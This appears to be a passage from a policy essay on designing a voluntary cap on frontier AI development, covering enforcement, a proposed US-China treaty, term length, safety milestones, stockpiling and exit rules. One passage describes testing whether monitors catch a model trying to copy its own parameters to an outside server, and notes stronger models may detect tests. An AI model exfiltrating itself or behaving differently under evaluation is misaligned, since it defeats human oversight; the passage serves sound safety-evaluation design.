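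The agreement could provide for contractual damages, with each developer depositing money that it would lose after a breach. If a breach is worth $5 billion to a developer and the others have an even chance of discovering it, the deposit must exceed $10 billion to deter it, which newcomers could not afford. American courts also won't enforce a contract that violates competition law, or a penalty far above the likely loss, so this method would need an exemption from competition law, granted by Congress, and careful drafting.

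Governments have stronger tools, such as stopping a training run or restricting access to chips. Developers that jointly asked Nvidia to cut off a rival would risk a lawsuit over an illegal boycott. Signatories to a voluntary cap could plan for government help in serious cases but could not depend on it, because an administration that wanted faster progress might do nothing or protect a favoured company.

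A voluntary cap could therefore respond in stages:

1. The signatory explains the suspected excess within a few days.
2. A shared evaluator checks the explanation and publishes its finding.
3. The signatory repays the excess, at a higher rate if it hid it.
4. If it refuses, the others may match the excess for one quarter.
5. If it continues, they ask the government to act and renegotiate the cap without it.

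Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities share fisheries, pastures and irrigation, found that in arrangements that lasted, members started with light penalties and increased them for repeated or serious offences. The communities she studied could usually survive a first offence. But if a single training run could produce an uncontrollable model, a graduated response would come too late, and the signatories would have to prevent the run.

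### The case for a binding treaty

That concern leads some researchers to reject voluntary limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They argue that if only cautious developers stop, the others will continue. They also consider voluntary registration of chips insufficient, because some owners would refuse and each country would suspect the other of hiding chips.

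The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) in a monitored facility. Governments would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence, so that better methods did not undermine the limits on compute.

A country suspected of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, an executive council can investigate, and the country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council calling for an inspection. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, and the others promise not to treat this as aggression.

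A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. It could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence. These terms would close the easiest escape from a voluntary cap, which is for a developer to withdraw and use everything it has learned.

The draft has a serious weakness in how it would constrain the United States and China. They would be the council's first members, and the council can order an inspection only by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would still have its intelligence services, to which the draft gives a formal role, but neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. The harshest penalties are therefore most credible against the countries least likely to build superintelligence first.

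Part of the design is also out of date. Scher and colleagues focus on training because the models that existed in August 2025 did not clearly seem able to do research that would advance the creation of superintelligence. They write that once models can substantially automate AI development, a treaty must also control how people use them, which requires more intrusive monitoring. A year later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. A treaty signed now would probably need controls on use from the start.

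A binding text does not guarantee compliance either. The tin and coffee agreements were treaties, and both collapsed, while the voluntary gold agreement kept its ceiling for fifteen years. The comparison favors the gold agreement, though, because the central banks had less reason to cheat. Scher and colleagues themselves cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A treaty's main advantage over a voluntary cap is that governments can force companies that would never have signed to comply, and can restrict the supply of chips to countries that stay out.

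Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and propose working toward the treaty in stages. Governments could begin by setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials and locating the world's AI chips. The same chip records could be used to check signatories' reports under a voluntary cap, well before any government agreed to enforce a limit.

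## Setting the term, the review and the end of the cap

Few companies would promise to limit their output forever, so a voluntary cap needs a rule about when it ends. The central banks set a fixed term of five years.

### Five years at a time

Because the cap had a set term, traders knew the maximum amount of gold the signatories could sell before a stated date. In a 2019 statement, republished in Metals Mine's *ECB*, the Swiss National Bank credited the first agreement with helping to balance the market by making the signatories' intentions transparent.

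Because each agreement had a fixed term, the signatories also had to decide whether to write another when it ended. At each renewal they adjusted the ceiling to match what they meant to sell, raising it in 2004, lowering it in 2009 and removing it in 2014. Unused allowance expired with each agreement. In late August 2009 the signatories had about 629 tonnes left under the second agreement, and the third did not let them carry any of it over.

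Each agreement ran out on 26 September, and the signatories always announced what would follow before that date.

| Decision | Announced | Days before expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Second agreement | 8 March 2004 | 202 |
| Third agreement | 7 August 2009 | 50 |
| Fourth agreement | 19 May 2014 | 130 |
| No renewal | 26 July 2019 | 62 |

Without an early announcement, traders who expected heavy selling from 27 September could have sold short in August. That would have lowered the price and given central banks with planned sales a reason to use up their remaining allowance before the price fell further. Publishing the next agreement early removed the uncertainty that could start such a rush. When the third agreement appeared, John Reade of the bank UBS said it removed "the small chance" that European central banks would dump gold without restraint, according to *Europe Central Banks Agree to Third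 Cap on Gold Sales* (2009).

He was right to call the chance small, since the signatories had nearly stopped selling. Only the 2004 renewal came while several central banks still had gold to sell, and the signatories announced it further in advance than the others. It passed calmly, but we can't tell from a single case how much the early notice helped.

Game theory gives a more general reason to renew early. In the repeated game described earlier, a developer keeps to the cap because a breach would end the others' restraint in later rounds. In a known final round there are no later rounds to protect, so it breaches. Its rivals expect this and breach one round earlier, and by the same reasoning the agreement can unravel back to the first round.

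Suppose, though, that the signatories will renew the agreement for good with probability r, provided nobody has breached it. With the earlier payoffs (T for breaking away, R for mutual restraint, P for racing) and a weight of w on the next round, restraint in the final round pays if

r ≥ (T − R)(1 − w)/(w(R − P)).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, a patient party that gives the future a weight of 0.9 keeps to the cap if it sees at least an 11 percent chance of renewal. A party that gives it a weight of 0.6 needs a 67 percent chance. Central banks could leave renewal until seven weeks before the end, but impatient AI developers would need to know much sooner whether the cap would be renewed.

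### How long an AI cap should run

A five-year term is too long for a cap on AI. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, so a five-year cap set in 2022 would have rested on an outdated rate of progress for most of its term. The rate may soon change again. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026).

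The longer the term, the more harm a wrong forecast can do. If signatories lower a compute ceiling on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, and it actually rises tenfold, the ceiling will be 14 percent too high after three months, 67 percent too high after a year, and almost 13 times as high as it should be after five years.

A three-month cap would expire at about the time the first findings came out, since METR took twelve weeks to assess Anthropic. Very short terms also expire more often, and each expiry is another chance for a signatory to leave. A reasonable compromise is a one-year term that the signatories review every six months and extend by another six. They could then correct their numbers twice a year, and the cap would always have at least six months left unless they failed to agree on an extension.

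The most important choice in this part of the design is probably what happens if the signatories fail to agree. Under a fixed term, the cap ends, so a developer that wants to race only has to stall the talks. Under automatic renewal, the existing limits continue until a signatory formally objects, which is uncomfortable for a company that has told its staff and the public that it favours pacing.

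However, automatic renewal can prolong badly chosen limits. If a compute ceiling renews, its schedule of cuts has to renew too. The text must also specify what happens when a signatory objects. If one objection ended the cap for everybody, the least committed signatory would decide how long it lasted. It is safer for an objection to release only the objector, after a period of notice.

### Limits that lift when safety catches up

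Pachocki's common limits would last until a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI is reached, rather than until a fixed date. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he mentions a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning as one tool this might require. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman made a similar argument in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and they expect the limits to move as confidence in safety improves and people become more capable.

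*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not settled the threshold or how a developer would pass. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment that borrows the essay's title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair to the current proposal, since a limit without a number can't stop anyone. But somebody could make milestones quite precise, so the criticism is not a reason to reject them.

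For example, evaluators could have a model attempt forbidden actions, such as copying its own parameters to an outside server, while the developer's monitor tries to catch it. If the monitor caught all 299 independent attempts, the evaluators could be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 attempts of that kind (because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05). If it missed one, they would need to run more tests or the developer would need to improve the monitor.

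Even this milestone leaves a gap, because evaluators can only test models below the limit, while passing allows developers to build models above it. Pachocki himself expects stronger models to be better at noticing tests and harder to audit. Each new limit should therefore be only slightly above the last, with a new test before each increase.

Unlike a date, a milestone gives developers a selfish reason to fund safety research, but nobody knows when they will reach it. If Lifland is right that high confidence in alignment is many years away, developers would spend those years under growing pressure to leave the agreement, or to persuade the judge that they had met the milestone.

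### Who decides that a milestone has been met

Pachocki wants developers to check each other's safety claims. They have the expertise, but they also have a stake in the answer. A developer that is behind gains by rejecting the leader's claims, and two developers at the limit gain by approving each other's. In his September essay, *An Alien Mind*, he names outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies as possible enforcers of shared safety requirements, and any of them would make a better judge.

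An industry standards body is another candidate. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one in September, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Hassabis proposed the idea in a July essay and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American stockbrokers fund and a federal agency supervises. The body would test models before deployment, so its remit would have to grow to cover training and internal use. Karpf's objection to an industry that polices itself would apply unless the government had real power over the body.

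Lifland doubts that anyone can make these decisions without contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interest. But he sees more promise in capping research compute, because judging compliance only requires counting the compute used.

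His doubt is a good reason not to rely on a milestone alone. The limits could run for a year and renew automatically, with the milestone as the only way to raise them early. A shared evaluator would run the tests and publish the results, and a public agency would decide whether a developer had passed. If they could not agree, the limit would stay the same.

### Stockpiling before a known end

Unlike a central bank, which gained no gold by waiting for the gold agreement to expire, an AI developer that waits can accumulate chips, training data and unreleased research, and use them all once the cap ends. Much of this work no longer needs extra staff. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do three days of work for each day that its human researchers do.

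Take an invented case in which developers agree to train nothing stronger than their current models for one year. Call the improvement they would make in a normal month "one month of progress". If all work towards better models stopped, every later level of capability would arrive 12 months late. Suppose instead that:

- researchers use small models to find methods worth 6 months of progress at full scale
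- other staff collect data and build training tasks worth 1 month
- the companies keep buying chips, which let them work at one and a half times normal speed for the first 6 months after expiry, a gain of 3 months.

Together these undo 10 of the 12 months of delay. Limits on preparation would preserve more of it. A ceiling on all compute for capabilities research might halve the stored research, and a rule reserving newly bought chips for serving customers until some months after the cap expires might cut the gain from chips to 1 month.

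| Months of delay undone by | No limits on preparation | Limits on preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased research | 6 | 3 |
| Data and training tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Extra chips | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 5 |
| **Delay that remains** | **2** | **7** |

The first column is not especially pessimistic. The AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay implies that continued research undoes about 94 percent of the delay. This is only a rough comparison, because the delay covers one stage of one company's work.

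Stockpiling also makes progress more abrupt. In the example without limits on preparation, the first models trained after expiry would contain 7 months of progress at once. Safety researchers would have had an extra year to prepare, but they would have less time to study each step.

To address this, the limit could rise by 1.25 months of progress every month instead of disappearing on the last day. A year after expiry, models would then be 9 months behind where they would have been without a cap, instead of 2. But the developers would still have most of their stockpile. At this rate they would need 40 months to use up a 10-month stockpile and 20 months for a 5-month one, and if the limit were lifted sooner, they could release the rest at once. The two clauses therefore work best together.

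If the cap ends at a milestone instead of on a fixed date, developers can't time their purchases to its end. They would still gain from having the largest stockpile when the cap lifted.

Waiting periods suffer less from this problem, because each model's wait ends separately and lasts only weeks. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially, so the rule could tighten between reviews.

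### When a signatory leaves

None of the four gold statements contains a procedure for leaving early, and Britain left only at a renewal. An AI developer that has made a breakthrough might not wait that long, so a cap should require notice before a developer leaves.

Six months' notice would be longer than the usual gap between the leading American developers. The departing company would keep to its limits and continue to admit evaluators during that time. If it didn't, the others could respond as they would to any other breach.

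Notice is less useful if the company giving it can use the time to prepare. In the example, developers stockpile research and data equal to 7 months of progress each year. Six months of notice would then add 3.5 months to the stockpile, and the other developers would gain only 2.5 months of real delay. With limits on preparation, they would gain 4 months.

The remaining signatories then have to decide whether to go on. If the cap ended automatically whenever anyone left, each signatory could threaten the rest with leaving. But if it continued unchanged, the departing company would get what it wanted, a race in which only its rivals hold back. An automatic review during the notice period avoids both problems. If a small developer leaves, the others can cancel its quota and continue. If the leading developer leaves, they could raise their own limits, but only enough to match what it actually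 trains.

### When an outsider overtakes the group

The same principle can apply to a developer that never signed. The best score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 14 points a year, so a six-month lead equals about 7 points. The signatories could agree to hold a review once an outsider came within 3 points of them, which at that pace would give them about eleven weeks before it caught up. If the outsider passed them, their cap would rise to its level.

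The margin is necessary because an outsider's best model may still be secret. The shared evaluator should also test the outsider's released models itself, since signatories that want to escape the cap have a reason to exaggerate how good those models are.

Lifland recommends something similar between countries. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions in the meantime.

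The likely signatories may disagree about this clause. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which implies that the limits should no longer apply if a Chinese developer pulls ahead. Stanciuc notes that Altman has said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. Taken literally, that means a limit tied to a safety milestone should stay in force even then. Developers should settle this before they sign, because they would have little time to argue once an outsider succeeded.

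If the cap instead becomes unnecessary, the signatories could end it in two stages, as the central banks did when they dropped the ceiling in 2014 but kept the promise to coordinate until 2019. Developers could lift the limits but keep the evaluators and the advance notice of large training runs for another year. Each developer could also publish its plans for the year after expiry, much as the central banks did in 2019. The evaluators could check whether any developer was starting to use a stockpile.
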